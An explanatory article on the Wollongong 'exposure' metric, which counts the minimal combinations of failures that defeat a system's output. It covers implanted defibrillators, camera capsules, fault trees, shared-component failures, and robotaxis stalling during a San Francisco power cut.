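# Exposure metrics for autonomous systems: measuring and reducing the openings for manipulation and misuse

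## What is exposure, and how does it differ from risk?

An exposure metric counts the weaknesses that a technological system's design creates for the person who depends on it. The engineer Lindsay Robertson developed the metric with Katina Michael, Albert Munoz and other colleagues at the University of Wollongong in Australia. They began with supply systems such as water, electricity and fuel, went on to medical implants, and in 2019 extended the idea to autonomous machines whose decisions carry ethical weight. Unlike most safety assessments, the metric doesn't include an estimate of how likely a failure or an attack is. The main question about the metric is whether that omission is a merit or a defect.

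An implanted defibrillator monitors the heartbeat of a patient prone to rhythms too fast or too chaotic to pump blood, and delivers a shock when it detects one. Robertson and Munoz (2017), in *System Configuration Contributions to Vulnerability*, used it as their test case because a wearer faces a high probability of death or severe disability without it, and because manufacturers were adding remote access to implants. Remote access lets doctors monitor the patient more accurately and from a distance.

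Before an implant is connected to a network, the patient depends on a battery, wiring, electronics and a program, all inside the body. Afterwards, the patient may also depend on a home router, a network provider, a manufacturer's server and the passwords of the people who run that server. An outage in a distant data centre may now affect the patient, depending on the implant's design. An implant that waits for remote instructions will not fire when the link is down, but one that only reports over the link still will.

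### Hazards, weaknesses and the person at the end

A hazard is an accidental or intended event that can do harm. A weakness is a part, input or link whose failure or corruption can spoil the system's output. Neither does damage unless the two meet. In *Engineering-Based Design Methodology for Embedding Ethics in Autonomous Robots*, Robertson, Abbas and colleagues (2019) borrow an idea from the study of engineered nanomaterials, where exposure means the potential for contact between a hazard and whatever receives it.

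The list of hazards therefore changes with the design. Adding a weakness turns outside events that were harmless into hazards, and removing one stops the matching events from being hazards. For example, a router failure is a hazard to the owner of a defibrillator that needs the network, but only a nuisance to the owner of a self-contained one. Robertson and Munoz point out that when people miss a weakness, they also miss the hazards that go with it.

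Exposure is the set of weaknesses that a system's configuration creates for its end user, counted without estimating likelihood. The result is a list of numbers, {E1, E2, E3, ...}. E1 is the number of single failures that defeat the output, and E2 is the number of pairs of failures that defeat it together when neither would alone. A defibrillator's only battery adds 1 to E1.

Vulnerability is a patient's susceptibility to harm, and exposure is the part of it that the technology contributes. *A theory of exposure* (Robertson, Munoz Aneiros and Michael, 2018) measures exposure independently of geography and of social or economic circumstances. Two patients with the same implant therefore have the same exposure but different vulnerability if one lives beside a cardiac ward and the other a day's drive from the nearest hospital.

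Software security defines some of these words in terms of an attacker. *Introduction to Vulnerability Theory* (Christey and Harris, 2009), a draft vocabulary from the research organisation MITRE, defines a weakness as a type of behaviour that could let an attacker violate a product's security policy. It defines a vulnerability as one or more such weaknesses in a specific product that let someone reach resources beyond what the policy allows. A flat battery violates no policy, so it falls outside these definitions. The Wollongong group considers it as much a weakness as a stolen password, because the patient doesn't get the shock in either case.

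An autonomous system makes decisions and acts on them without a person approving each one. Autonomy comes in degrees, and a 1978 scale by the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. The main example in the 2019 paper by Robertson and colleagues is a camera capsule that a patient swallows. In a hypothetical future version, which they place at levels 8 to 10, computers would make a diagnosis from the camera's images and release a drug.

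A defibrillator already has narrow autonomy, since no doctor approves the shock. Robertson and Munoz define its service as firing "when and only when required". It can therefore go wrong through a failure to act, where the heart needs a shock and gets none, or through a wrongful action, where the device shocks a heart that is beating normally.

### From supply systems to robot ethics

The idea began at an infrastructure symposium in October 2013, where Robertson objected that researchers in infrastructure security used "vulnerable", "resilient" and even "risk" in so many senses that any metric built on them would be just as imprecise (*Technological Vulnerability*, 2014). Good metrics existed for networks that carry one service, but most researchers thought that adequately modelling the mixed, interconnected infrastructures that supply people was computationally intractable. Robertson proposed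 starting from the end user's position and asking how exposed that user was.

Robertson, Michael and Munoz Aneiros (2015), in *Supply system's technology configuration as a contributor to end-user vulnerability*, derived the measure directly from a system's configuration for each service. A planner could use it to find which systems contributed most to an individual's exposure and to rank proposed repairs by their effect. Robertson, Michael and Munoz (2017), in *Assessing technology system contributions to urban dweller vulnerabilities*, applied the approach to the goods and services on which city residents rely. The defibrillator article appeared in the same year. The approach applies to both a water supply and an implant because each is a chain of inputs and processes that ends at one person.

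In their 2019 paper in *Proceedings of the IEEE*, Robertson and colleagues changed the reason for counting. People learn ethical behaviour from parents and culture, feel empathy, and fear fines and prison. Robertson and colleagues observe that the threat of prison is unlikely to influence a robot. A person making the decision might also notice trouble and step in. A designer who hands the decision to a machine removes that chance, and the patient bears the consequences of the designer's choice.

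They draw two duties from this. The designer should narrow the machine's scope of decision until it can decide much as an ethical human would in the same setting, and should keep its exposure no larger than that of a non-autonomous system. They include the second duty because a machine with good decision rules could satisfy the first and still fail a patient when its camera, receiver or a remote service breaks down.

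Connecting the capsule to automated diagnostic services is attractive, and the authors expect such services to perform as well as most medical practitioners. They still call the connection an ethical problem, because the potential for malicious use is largely outside the designer's control. A designer who adds the link accepts, on the patient's behalf, a danger that neither of them can control. This is a good reason to treat exposure as one ethical test of a design, though the authors state that it is not the only way to evaluate one.

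### The argument against ordinary risk analysis

A conventional risk analysis starts with a description of the system. Experts then list what could go wrong and what harm would follow, and the analyst rates each combination. In its simplest numerical form the total risk is a sum,

R = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃ + ...,

where each p is the probability of an event and each c is the size of its consequences. Many organisations use a risk matrix in place of the arithmetic: a table that crosses bands of likelihood with bands of severity and gives a category, such as "medium", in each cell. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that the field has far more elaborate methods. Their quarrel is with the p, and with the list of events to which the analyst attaches it.

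A risk analysis starts from a list of hazards, so it can cover only those that somebody thought of, and the number of possible hazards is very large. Robertson and Munoz argue that this problem is worse for implants, because a device may stay in use for many years while new threats emerge. Analysts also tend to leave the system's exact configuration undefined, so the experts may have different machines in mind.

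This premise holds up well, although a list of parts can also be incomplete. An analyst who leaves the manufacturer's update server out of a system diagram will not count it. A reviewer can find the missing server by comparing the diagram with the actual machine, but can't check a list of future events this way.

Statistics can supply the probabilities where there are many past failures, but a new kind of implant has no such record, so its probabilities rest on expert judgement that is hard to defend. A single figure also doesn't show the state of the system. A system may absorb a disturbance under light load but fail from the same disturbance near capacity. The categories of a risk matrix are so broad that a system may stay in the same one when a designer changes its configuration, which makes them a poor guide to detailed design choices.

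On this point the 2019 paper cites the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, whose *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) showed that such tables can give identical ratings to very different risks and can even rank the smaller of two risks higher. This is a serious objection to the tables but a weaker one to probability itself, because Cox's complaint is that the tables distort the underlying quantities. An analyst who works with those quantities directly avoids the distortion.

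The last and boldest premise concerns deliberate harm. Robertson and Munoz write that an intended hazard happens every time someone elects to cause it, "and hence has a probability of occurrence of 1.0". Unlike lightning, a malicious person searches for weaknesses, including those that no risk assessment considered, and tries to defeat any countermeasures. Robertson and Munoz conclude that a count of weaknesses is more useful than a risk analysis where malicious threats are possible.

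Together, the premises imply that when a machine's failure could be grave, we should consider the consequences of each failure regardless of its probability. Robertson and colleagues repeat this rule in 2019, mainly because it is difficult to find every hazard and weakness and to justify experts' probability estimates. Their stated objections don't include the figure of 1.

### Is the probability of an attack really 1?

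Taken literally, the figure is wrong. It describes what happens once somebody has chosen to cause the hazard, and a patient also needs to know how likely anyone is to choose it. An attempt may fail as well. For a single weakness over a given period, the probability of deliberate harm is roughly

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt).

Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers target one implant in a hundred in a given year and that one attempt in ten succeeds. The yearly probability of harm is then one in a thousand. Setting that probability to 1 assumes that attackers target every implant and always succeed.

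Attackers also need knowledge, equipment and time, they risk arrest, and they can usually pick another target. If every intended hazard is assumed to have a probability of 1, a flaw that anyone on the internet can reach ranks equal to one that requires a specialist to stand beside the patient, provided that the consequences are the same. That assumption doesn't help a designer who has money to repair only one of them decide which to repair.

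In another 2008 paper, on terrorism, Cox criticised the formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence, partly because intelligent opponents respond to what defenders do. If a hospital protects one route, an attacker may take another, so an expert's fixed probability for either route can mislead. This supports the Wollongong suspicion of such numbers, but Cox's remedy was to model how an attacker would respond to each possible defence, not to assume that every attack will come.

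Adversarial risk analysis, which the statisticians David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks set out in 2009, takes a similar approach. The defender models the attacker's decision, based on the attacker's aims, resources and beliefs, and derives from it a probability for each possible attack. But a manufacturer would have to estimate the motives of unknown people over the whole life of an implant, and such estimates are the kind of expert judgement that Robertson and colleagues distrust.

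Port and Wilf (2017) accept the judgement openly in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Measuring Security*. They agree that security is hard to measure, either directly or through a stand-in such as the number of known vulnerabilities, and propose measuring the confidence and risk in the decisions that depend on it. A count of weaknesses is a similar stand-in, so their doubt also applies to the exposure metric.

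The best defense of the Wollongong position is to treat the attack probability of 1 as a working assumption rather than a literal claim. A designer chooses the parts and the links but can't control who will want to hurt or extort a patient ten years from now. The designer therefore assumes that someone will attack at a given point and examines what would happen to the patient. This makes sense where the attack could kill the patient and the weakness is easy to remove, because no plausible probability would change the decision to remove it.

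It makes less sense where removal is expensive or where the connection itself saves lives, because the designer has to weigh one danger against another and needs to know roughly how large each one is. The reply also leaves out some of what designers can do. They cannot control intentions, but they can make them harder to act on. A lock that makes an attack ten times harder may not change the count of weaknesses.

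Robertson has since reached the same number without assuming an attacker. In *Technological and Biological Systems' Resilience*, Robertson and Bond (2025) note that over a long enough time the probability that any given subsystem fails approaches 1. This limit holds for machines that nobody repairs, such as their example, the Voyager spacecraft, which carries no technician and no spare parts. It is less informative about an implant. A component with a constant 1% chance of failure each year has slightly under a 10% chance of failing within ten years, and takes about 69 years to reach a 50% chance.

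### Other meanings of "exposure"

Several neighbouring fields use "exposure" differently, and most of them include likelihood, which the Wollongong metric leaves out. In public health, *(Re-) conceptualising vulnerability as a part of risk in global health emergency* defines vulnerability as exposure multiplied by susceptibility, where exposure covers the likelihood and strength of an encounter with a disease-causing organism. Loss estimates in information security use an "exposure factor", the fraction of an asset's value that one incident would destroy.

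Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of software flaws, originally used "exposure" to mean a mistake, often in configuration, that gives an intruder a stepping stone into a system. A scheme for deciding which software flaws to fix first grades *system exposure* by how widely others can reach the system. It grades a system "open" if it is on the internet or a similar network where nobody can plausibly restrict access.

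Readers are most likely to confuse the exposure metric with the exposure classes in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Those classes run from E0 to E4 and describe how often a vehicle is in a driving situation where a malfunction would be dangerous. E3 in the standard marks a more common situation than E1, whereas in the exposure metric E1 counts single failures that defeat the output and E3 counts combinations of three.

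## How is exposure calculated?

An analyst calculates exposure by deciding what a machine must deliver, identifying the parts it needs to do so, and counting the smallest combinations of failures that would prevent delivery. The method uses only elementary logic, and an analyst can apply it to a small system by hand.

### From a machine to a list of numbers

The analyst begins with one output and a service level, the standard that the output has to meet. The machine either meets it or fails. A machine with several outputs needs a count for each. For the camera capsule, Robertson and colleagues separate two outcomes: passing through the patient without doing damage, and returning adequate images. Each outcome has its own model and its own exposure.

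Next, the analyst works backwards from the output. The machine delivers its output if its last process runs and has the inputs it needs. Each input either comes from outside the machine or is the output of an earlier process, so the analyst applies the same test to each earlier process until only basic parts and outside supplies remain. The analyst joins a process's inputs with AND if it needs all of them, or with OR if any one is enough.

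Take an invented and much simplified defibrillator with five parts: a battery, a program, a shock circuit and two leads, which are the wires that pick up the heart's signal. Either lead is enough. Then

shock = battery AND program AND shock circuit AND (lead 1 OR lead 2).

The third step is a truth table, which lists every combination of working and failed parts and the resulting output. Five parts that can each work or fail give 2⁵ = 32 rows. The defibrillator can deliver a shock in the three rows where the battery, program, circuit and at least one lead work, and it fails in the other 29.

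Most of those 29 rows are redundant. If the battery is dead, a broken lead makes no difference. The analyst therefore keeps only the combinations in which every failure is necessary. The battery, the program and the shock circuit each qualify alone, and the two leads qualify as a pair. E1 is 3 and E2 is 1, so the exposure is {3, 1}, followed by zeros.

A different service level can change the exposure even when the hardware stays the same, so an exposure figure means little without the service level. If the defibrillator must also distinguish a lethal rhythm from the fast pulse of a running patient, and needs both leads to do it, all five parts become single points of failure and the exposure is {5}.

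### The same count in fault tree analysis

Engineers have analysed failures this way since 1962, when Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis to study the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts from an unwanted event, such as "no shock", and works down through the combinations of causes that could produce it. A cut set is any set of failures that produces the event, and it is minimal if repairing any one of those failures would prevent the event.

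In the simplified defibrillator, the battery alone is a minimal cut set. The battery and one lead together are a cut set but not a minimal one, because repairing the lead alone doesn't restore the shock. E2 excludes this pair. Robertson and Munoz apply the same rule to larger combinations, so a group of three doesn't count if it contains a single failure or a pair that already counts. E1 is therefore the number of minimal cut sets with one member, E2 the number with two, and so on.

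AND and OR swap when an exposure model is converted to a fault tree or back, because an exposure model describes what the machine needs to work and a fault tree describes what makes it fail. A shock needs the battery AND the program, so there is no shock if the battery OR the program fails.

The two counts agree only if an extra failure never restores the correct output. This is true when a system fails to act, because breaking another part won't make a dead defibrillator fire. But an extra failure can prevent a wrongful action, as when a flat battery stops a faulty program from delivering an unneeded shock, so wrongful actions need a separate count.

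The 2019 paper mentions fault tree analysis only in passing, as one of several established methods. The arithmetic of the exposure metric is thus much older than the metric. The Wollongong group added the choice to count from the position of the person who depends on the output, and to stop before assigning probabilities. A fault tree analyst usually goes on to give each failure a probability and to calculate the probability of the unwanted event. Existing fault tree software can calculate exposure because it can list minimal cut sets.

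Security researchers have applied the same logic to attacks. *An Approach to Generate Attack Graphs with a Case Study* (2026) maps the routes an attacker could take to the most valuable assets in a control system, using a Siemens blueprint for water treatment plants. It treats an exploited component as equivalent to a failed one. An attacker has to exploit every flaw along a path, but needs to complete only one path. Of the 15 paths in one graph, two require a single catalogued software flaw, nine require two and four require three.

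In the exposure metric's notation, that would be {2, 9, 4}, if every path is minimal and no two paths use the same set of flaws. The study then incorporates probabilities, using a public system that scores how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw. One asset had 13 paths leading to it, fewer than another asset, but a higher overall probability of compromise, so path counts and probabilities can rank the same two assets in opposite orders.

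### Combining the exposure of two inputs

Each additional part doubles the length of a truth table, so it is easier to calculate each subsystem's exposure separately and then combine the results. Suppose that inputs A and B have no parts in common and have the exposures {A1, A2, A3, ...} and {B1, B2, B3, ...}.

If the output needs A AND B, anything that defeats either input defeats the output. The analyst adds the two lists component by component, as Robertson and Munoz do:

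{A1 + B1, A2 + B2, A3 + B3, ...}.

If A OR B is enough, the output fails only when both inputs fail. Every minimal combination for the output then consists of one minimal combination from A and one from B, and its size is the sum of their sizes. No single failure can defeat both inputs. The exact rule is

E1 = 0

E2 = A1×B1

E3 = A1×B2 + A2×B1

E4 = A1×B3 + A2×B2 + A3×B1,

and so on. For example, let A be {2, 1} and B be {3}. The AND rule gives {5, 1}. The OR rule gives {0, 6, 3}: six pairs, each with one single point of failure from A and one from B, and three groups of three, each with A's pair and one single point of failure from B.

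The analyst writes input A as the polynomial A1x + A2x² + A3x³ + ..., and B likewise, then adds the two for an AND relation or multiplies them for an OR relation. In the result, the number in front of each power of x is the corresponding entry in the exposure metric. For three or more inputs, the analyst repeats the addition or multiplication.

### A worked example with nine inputs

Robertson and Munoz illustrate the calculation with a system of nine inputs. Eight of them feed four AND relations, two inputs to each. The four results go into an OR relation, so any one of them is enough to satisfy it. The result of the OR and the ninth input go into a final AND.

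Each of the four pairs of inputs has the exposure {2}, because losing either member is enough to disable it. The OR relation fails only when all four have failed, which takes at least four failures, one from each. There are two ways to disable each pair, so the number of combinations is 2×2×2×2 = 16, and the exposure up to this point is {0, 0, 0, 16}. The ninth input adds a single point of failure. The exposure of the whole system is

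{1, 0, 0, 16}.

A full truth table for the nine inputs has 512 rows, and the output fails in 337 of them. Only 17 of those rows are minimal. An analyst who forgot the minimality condition and counted all the failing rows by their number of failures, starting from one, would get {1, 8, 28, 72, ...}. Each of the eight pairs combines the failure of the ninth input with one irrelevant failure. The list would therefore make a system with one serious weakness look as if it had dozens.

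Robertson and Munoz expect the later entries of the metric to tend to decrease, because larger combinations can't include smaller ones that already count. This exclusion does limit the later entries. If a system has N inputs and n of them are single points of failure, only the other N − n can form pairs, so E2 can't exceed (N − n)(N − n − 1)/2, which is 28 in this example. But redundancy moves combinations to later entries and multiplies them, as the 16 in their example illustrates, so a large number late in the list is no sign of a poor design. Three independent channels with ten essential parts each have an exposure of {0, 0, 1000}, yet they are much safer than one such channel, at {10}, if failures are rare and independent.

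### An error in the published OR formula

For OR relations, Robertson and Munoz give a general formula in place of the product. It appears to be a power of two:

2 to the power of (A1 − 1) + (B1 − 1) + (C1 − 1) + ...

In the example with nine inputs, the formula gives 2 to the power of 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, or 16, which is correct. If the 2 were a multiplier, the formula would give 8 and contradict the example, so the power is the more plausible reading.

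The formula works there because 2^(n − 1) equals n when n is 1 or 2. With three single points of failure in an input, it gives 4 instead of 3, and the gap widens quickly as n grows.

| Single points of failure in each input | Exact product | Power-of-two formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 and 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 1, 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3, 3 and 3 | 27 | 64 |
| 10 and 10 | 100 | 262,144 |
| 0, 2 and 2 | 0 | 2 |

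The last row of the table shows a different kind of error. The formula gives 2, but the exact answer is zero because an input with no single point of failure can't take part in a combination of three single failures.

The article says to calculate E4 and the entries after it in the same way as E3. For three inputs, this seems to mean that E4 depends on A2, B2 and C2, the numbers of pairs in each input. But a pair from each of three inputs makes six failures, which belong in E6. The exact E4 takes a pair from one input and a single failure from each of the other two:

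E4 = A2×B1×C1 + A1×B2×C1 + A1×B1×C2.

These errors matter most when a designer is deciding whether a backup is worthwhile. If the main channel and the backup each have ten essential parts, adding the backup creates 100 pairs. An analyst who used the formula would report more than a quarter of a million and might conclude that the backup had made things worse. E1 is unaffected, since both methods give zero. The truth table that Robertson and colleagues described in 2019 avoids the problem because it doesn't use the formula. The exact product also avoids it.

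### Parts that serve two channels

Both exact rules assume that the inputs have no parts in common. Real machines often violate this assumption, and the consequences are worse for OR than for AND.

Suppose a machine has two redundant channels, each with a sensor and a power supply, and needs only one channel to work. With separate power supplies, each channel is {2} and the OR rule gives {0, 4}. If the channels share a power supply, each one still needs two parts, so an analyst who looks at them one at a time will again write {2} for each and get {0, 4}. But losing the shared supply now disables both channels, and the OR rule misses this single point of failure, which the metric is meant to find. The correct exposure is {1, 1}, which counts the power supply alone and the two sensors as a pair.

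If the output needs both channels, the error is in the opposite direction. The AND rule adds {2} and {2} to get {4}, but the correct answer is {3} because the rule counts the one power supply twice. This makes the design look worse than it is but doesn't hide a danger.

The remedy is to take the shared part out before applying the rules. The expression

(power AND sensor 1) OR (power AND sensor 2)

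has the same truth table as

power AND (sensor 1 OR sensor 2).

In the second version, every part appears once. The two sensors give {0, 1}, the power supply adds {1}, and the total is {1, 1}. If the links are too complex for each part to appear only once, a complete truth table or fault tree software still gives the right count, as long as the analyst uses the same name for the shared part everywhere.

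The parts of the camera capsule overlap in this way. For the version that a medical practitioner controls, Robertson and colleagues list eight parts that can each defeat imaging on their own and seven that can each defeat the release of medication. The practitioner and the capsule's battery are on both lists, so if there is one of each, a treatment that needs both functions has an E1 of 13. Adding the lengths of the two lists gives 15 because it counts the practitioner and the battery twice.

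Shared software is harder to see than a shared battery. On its first flight in 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement, so that one could take over from the other. Both ran identical software, and the same calculation error shut them down within a fraction of a second of each other. The rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. An analyst who counted only the physical units would have put them in E2 as a pair, while counting their common program as a part would have added 1 to E1.

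Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems within organisations, covers it with stress scenarios, severe but plausible conditions that a system and its operators should be able to withstand. These include the failure of a shared component. The framework requires at least one scenario for each high-consequence entry in its register and for any system with authority to act at scale. Like the exposure metric, the scenarios do not require a probability.

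### How finely should an analyst divide a machine?

A count of parts depends on what the analyst treats as one part, a choice engineers call granularity. Robertson and colleagues list eight single points of failure in the capsule's imaging system: the battery, the LED illumination, the "CMOS camera chip and lens", the program that compresses the images, the system that selects frames, the transmitter, the practitioner's receiver and the practitioner. E1 is therefore 8, but it becomes 9 if the analyst lists the chip and lens separately, although the capsule is the same.

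The paper calls for a pragmatic approach and refers designers to Robertson's 2017 doctoral thesis, which proposes practical criteria for granularity. The thesis also requires analysts to define failure as not delivering an output that a later process or the final user needs, which rules out some meaningless divisions. A scratch on the lens is not a failure if the images are still good enough for diagnosis, and a component whose output nobody uses doesn't count.

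However, the definition doesn't settle whether the lens and chip are one part or two. They could count as one because together they supply the image that the compression program needs, or as two because the lens alone supplies the focused light that the chip needs. A sensible test is whether a designer could change one without the other. To compare a proposed design that has a spare lens with one that has a spare chip, the analyst has to count them separately.

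When two designs contain the same camera as an essential part, how finely it is divided usually does not affect the comparison, because an extra part adds 1 to both totals. Redundancy magnifies the effect: two independent imaging chains with eight parts each have an E2 of 64, but listing their lenses separately raises it to 81. Comparing E2 between manufacturers' devices is therefore risky unless both used the same division.

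An E1 of zero is less sensitive to how finely an analyst divides the system than a higher count is. Splitting an essential part into several necessary pieces turns one single point of failure into several, but it does not create one in a system that had none. There are two exceptions. An analyst who looks more closely at an apparently single part may find a spare inside it, which lowers the count, or may find that two apparently separate parts share a component, which raises E1 from zero. Finer division is most useful where a system is supposed to have redundancy, because a hidden shared part would matter most there.

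In *A theory of exposure*, Robertson and colleagues examined the accuracy, precision and scaling of the measure. How finely the diagram divides the machine affects all three. A count can be accurate only if the diagram matches the machine, including any part that two channels share. It is precise enough for comparisons only if two analysts who follow the same instructions would divide the machine in the same way. A second analyst could test this by doing an independent count.

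How well the calculation scales depends partly on the number of cases to test. A truth table for 50 parts has about 1,100 trillion rows, which is too many to list. An analyst who wants only E1 and E2 needs to test just the 50 single failures and 1,225 pairs, or 1,275 cases in all. Even 1,000 parts require only 500,500 tests, which a computer can run quickly. An analyst can therefore divide a system into many small parts and still calculate the first two entries of the metric, but later entries soon require much more computation.

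Both the number of parts in a system and the number of people who depend on it can grow. Robertson (2020), in *The technological 'exposure' of populations; characterisation and future reduction*, extended the measure from individuals to populations and judged population exposure to be high and increasing. This addresses a gap in the individual count, which leaves out how many people a weakness affects. A weakness in one patient's battery and a weakness in a server that 10,000 patients rely on each add 1 to a patient's E1, but the server's failure harms all 10,000 at once.

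### The proposed limit of zero

For a potentially life-threatening output from an autonomous machine, Robertson and colleagues suggest it would be reasonable to require E1 < 1 and E2 < 1. Both are whole numbers, so both must be zero, which means that no single failure or pair of failures may defeat the output.

Whether the limit applies depends on the output. If the capsule's imaging fails and it releases no medication, the patient loses a diagnosis or a treatment but is in no immediate danger from the device, which passes through the body, so the limit does not apply. A defibrillator is subject to the limit, and the simplified defibrillator, at {3, 1}, violates both parts of it.

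The limit is hard to meet, partly because the whole device has to fit in a patient's chest. One way is to build three complete channels, each with its own battery, program, shock circuit and lead. If the channels are independent, the exposure is {0, 0, 64}, and the device has 12 parts instead of five. The three programs would have to differ, or an error common to all of them would bring E1 back to 1. A switch that selects which channel fires would also be a single point of failure, so each channel must be able to act without it.

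Extra channels also make a machine more complex. The 2019 paper cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that failure is inevitable in any sufficiently complex system. The paper responds that an evaluation of exposure can still identify and assess improvements. That is true, but it doesn't show that the third channel is always an improvement. A third battery could add bulk and heat, and its wiring could create faults that weren't in the original diagram.

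The limit is separate from the other requirement, that an autonomous system be no more exposed than a non-autonomous one. If the non-autonomous version has an E1 of 8, an autonomous version with an E1 of 7 and no change in the later entries meets that requirement, but its E1 is still far from zero. For a life-threatening output, a designer who accepts both requirements has to follow the stricter one.

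The limit also depends on an assumption about likelihood, although the metric leaves likelihood out. If each part fails independently with a small probability p in a given period, the probability that the output fails is roughly

E1×p + E2×p² + E3×p³ + ...

With p at 1%, each single point of failure adds about one chance in a hundred, each pair one in ten thousand, and each group of three one in a million. It therefore makes sense to sort failures by the size of the combination and remove the smallest combinations first. A designer has reason to prefer {0, 0, 64} to {1} only if they believe that three failures together are rarer than one.

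That belief is reasonable for worn-out batteries and broken wires, but much less so for a deliberate attack. An attacker who can disable one channel may be able to disable the other two with the same tool at about the same time. If p is 1, the value Robertson and Munoz assign to intended hazards, three failures together are as certain as one, and the zeros offer no protection. The limit helps against an attacker only to the extent that each channel takes separate effort to defeat.

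## How much do external connections add?

A connection to an outside system adds all of that system's exposure if the machine can't deliver its output without it. If the machine can work without the connection, the connection adds less exposure and can even remove a single point of failure. The Wollongong group uses the term "contributory system" for another system that supplies an input. Examples include an electricity supply, a mobile network and a manufacturer's server, each of which has its own parts, programs and suppliers.

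### Required and optional connections

The simplified defibrillator described earlier has an exposure of {3, 1}. Suppose its manufacturer adds a remote service that reads the heart's signal on a server. Besides the implant's battery, which is already counted, the service needs a receiver in the implant, a bedside relay, the patient's internet line, a login system, a server and the server's program. Losing any one of these six stops the service. The server also has two power supplies but needs only one. The service's exposure is therefore {6, 1}. These figures are invented, but the exposure of a real service would be calculated the same way.

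The effect on the patient depends on how the designer joins the service to the implant.

| Role of the remote service | Exposure for a failure to shock |
|---|---|
| It receives reports but can't affect the shock | {3, 1} |
| The implant needs its approval before every shock | {9, 2} |
| It can order a shock if the implant's own program fails | {2, 7, 1} |

If the implant needs approval to deliver a shock, the relation is AND, so the two lists are added together. A server failure then prevents the shock, just as a dead battery does.

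If the service is a backup for the program, the relation is OR. The program on its own is a single point of failure, so the pair of inputs has an exposure of {0, 6, 1}. The battery, the shock circuit and the two leads add {2, 1}. This design has ten combinations of failures, compared with four for the unconnected implant, but one fewer single point of failure. If failures are rare and independent, the patient is safer with the connection.

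All three counts cover failures to act. The comparison changes for wrongful actions. In the backup arrangement, the server can order a shock by itself, which reduces the danger of a missed shock but creates the danger of one the patient doesn't need. A server that can only approve shocks can withhold one, but it can't deliver one unless the implant's program also calls for it.

A required connection adds everything behind it to the system, but not all of those parts are single points of failure. Data can take many routes across the middle of the internet, so the loss of one router there rarely matters. The parts without a substitute tend to be the patient's router and line at one end and the manufacturer's login system and server at the other. An internet connection may add only a handful to E1 even though the network has millions of parts. The duplicated parts appear in later entries, which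 is why Robertson and Munoz observe that a contributory system makes the metric longer.

### The defibrillator analysis

Connected implants were already on sale when Robertson and Munoz wrote about defibrillators in 2017. Medtronic had announced an app-based monitoring system for pacemakers in late 2015. Robertson and Munoz reason that if an implant is controlled over the internet, the E1 and E2 of the internet connection add to those of the implant. The connection adds nothing if the implant's control does not use it, or if the designer includes "a local isolation". They conclude that a contributory system is almost certain to add substantial exposure.

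This argument rests on structure. The article reproduces drawings from a 1991 defibrillator patent to show how complex the device is, but it doesn't give a full exposure count for a defibrillator with or without a connection, so no figure supports the word "substantial". Robertson and colleagues are no more specific in 2019, when they describe a clinic's internet connection as "a large suite of exposure points". They add that dropping a mandatory internet connection often cut total exposure dramatically in their other projects, but they don't report those counts.

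A required system with at least one single point of failure of its own must raise E1. The size of the increase has to be counted, and it could differ greatly between a service that runs on one machine and a service with a spare for everything.

The article also doesn't define "local isolation" precisely enough. If it means the implant only sends reports, the connection's contribution is zero, as the authors claim. If it means the implant can fall back on a local controller, the contribution moves to the pairs and larger combinations but doesn't disappear.

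The authors suggest that relying on an outside source can sometimes lower E1. A built-in battery adds to E1, and a designer could eliminate that contribution by drawing power from a source that is available everywhere, such as stray radio energy. Many transmitters would then stand in an OR relation. The logic is sound, but the engineering is doubtful because stray radio signals carry very little power and the circuit that collects it would be a new single point of failure.

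### An outage: robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

No one has published the full count, so documented incidents are the best available test. Accidental outages give cleaner evidence about dependence than attacks do, because no one chooses where they occur.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, including traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis there don't need working lights in principle, because they treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes send requests for a remote worker to confirm their choice, and so many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, leaving cars waiting in streets that were already congested.

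In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area during the peak of the outage. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which matches Waymo's figures. SFCTA also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo counted stops, and one car can stop several times, so fewer separate cars may have stalled.

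At an intersection where the car wanted confirmation, the exposure model is roughly

crossing = car's own systems AND (traffic light OR remote confirmation).

The power cut took away both the traffic light and the confirmation, which look like a pair that would belong in E2. It put out the lights directly, and it delayed the confirmations through the behaviour of the other cars, because every car in the area lost the traffic lights at the same time. An analyst who modelled only one car would have had no reason to connect the two, since the remote workers' computers don't run on the same circuit as the traffic lights.

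The remote service's staff were still answering, but too slowly, so the service hadn't failed in the ordinary sense either. A truth table has no row for "slow", but an analyst can write a time limit into the service level and count a late answer as a failure. Whether the service meets that limit then depends on how many other cars are sending requests. Robertson and Munoz criticise ordinary risk analysis for ignoring how close a system is to its capacity, but their own metric ignores it too.

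Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) describes a second outside dependence. The cars use cellular networks to reach their remote helpers, and the outage knocked those networks out too. In its account, Waymo blames the backlog and doesn't mention lost connections. A backlog would call for more staff and lost connections would call for a better radio link, but in both explanations the weakness is outside the car.

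The people who suffered most were outside the cars. SFCTA reports that at least three of the cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. A count made for the taxi's passengers leaves out the patient waiting for that ambulance. An analyst could add a separate output, such as "the car leaves the road clear", and count the failures that prevent it. The method allows this, but a designer who thinks only of the customer won't do it.

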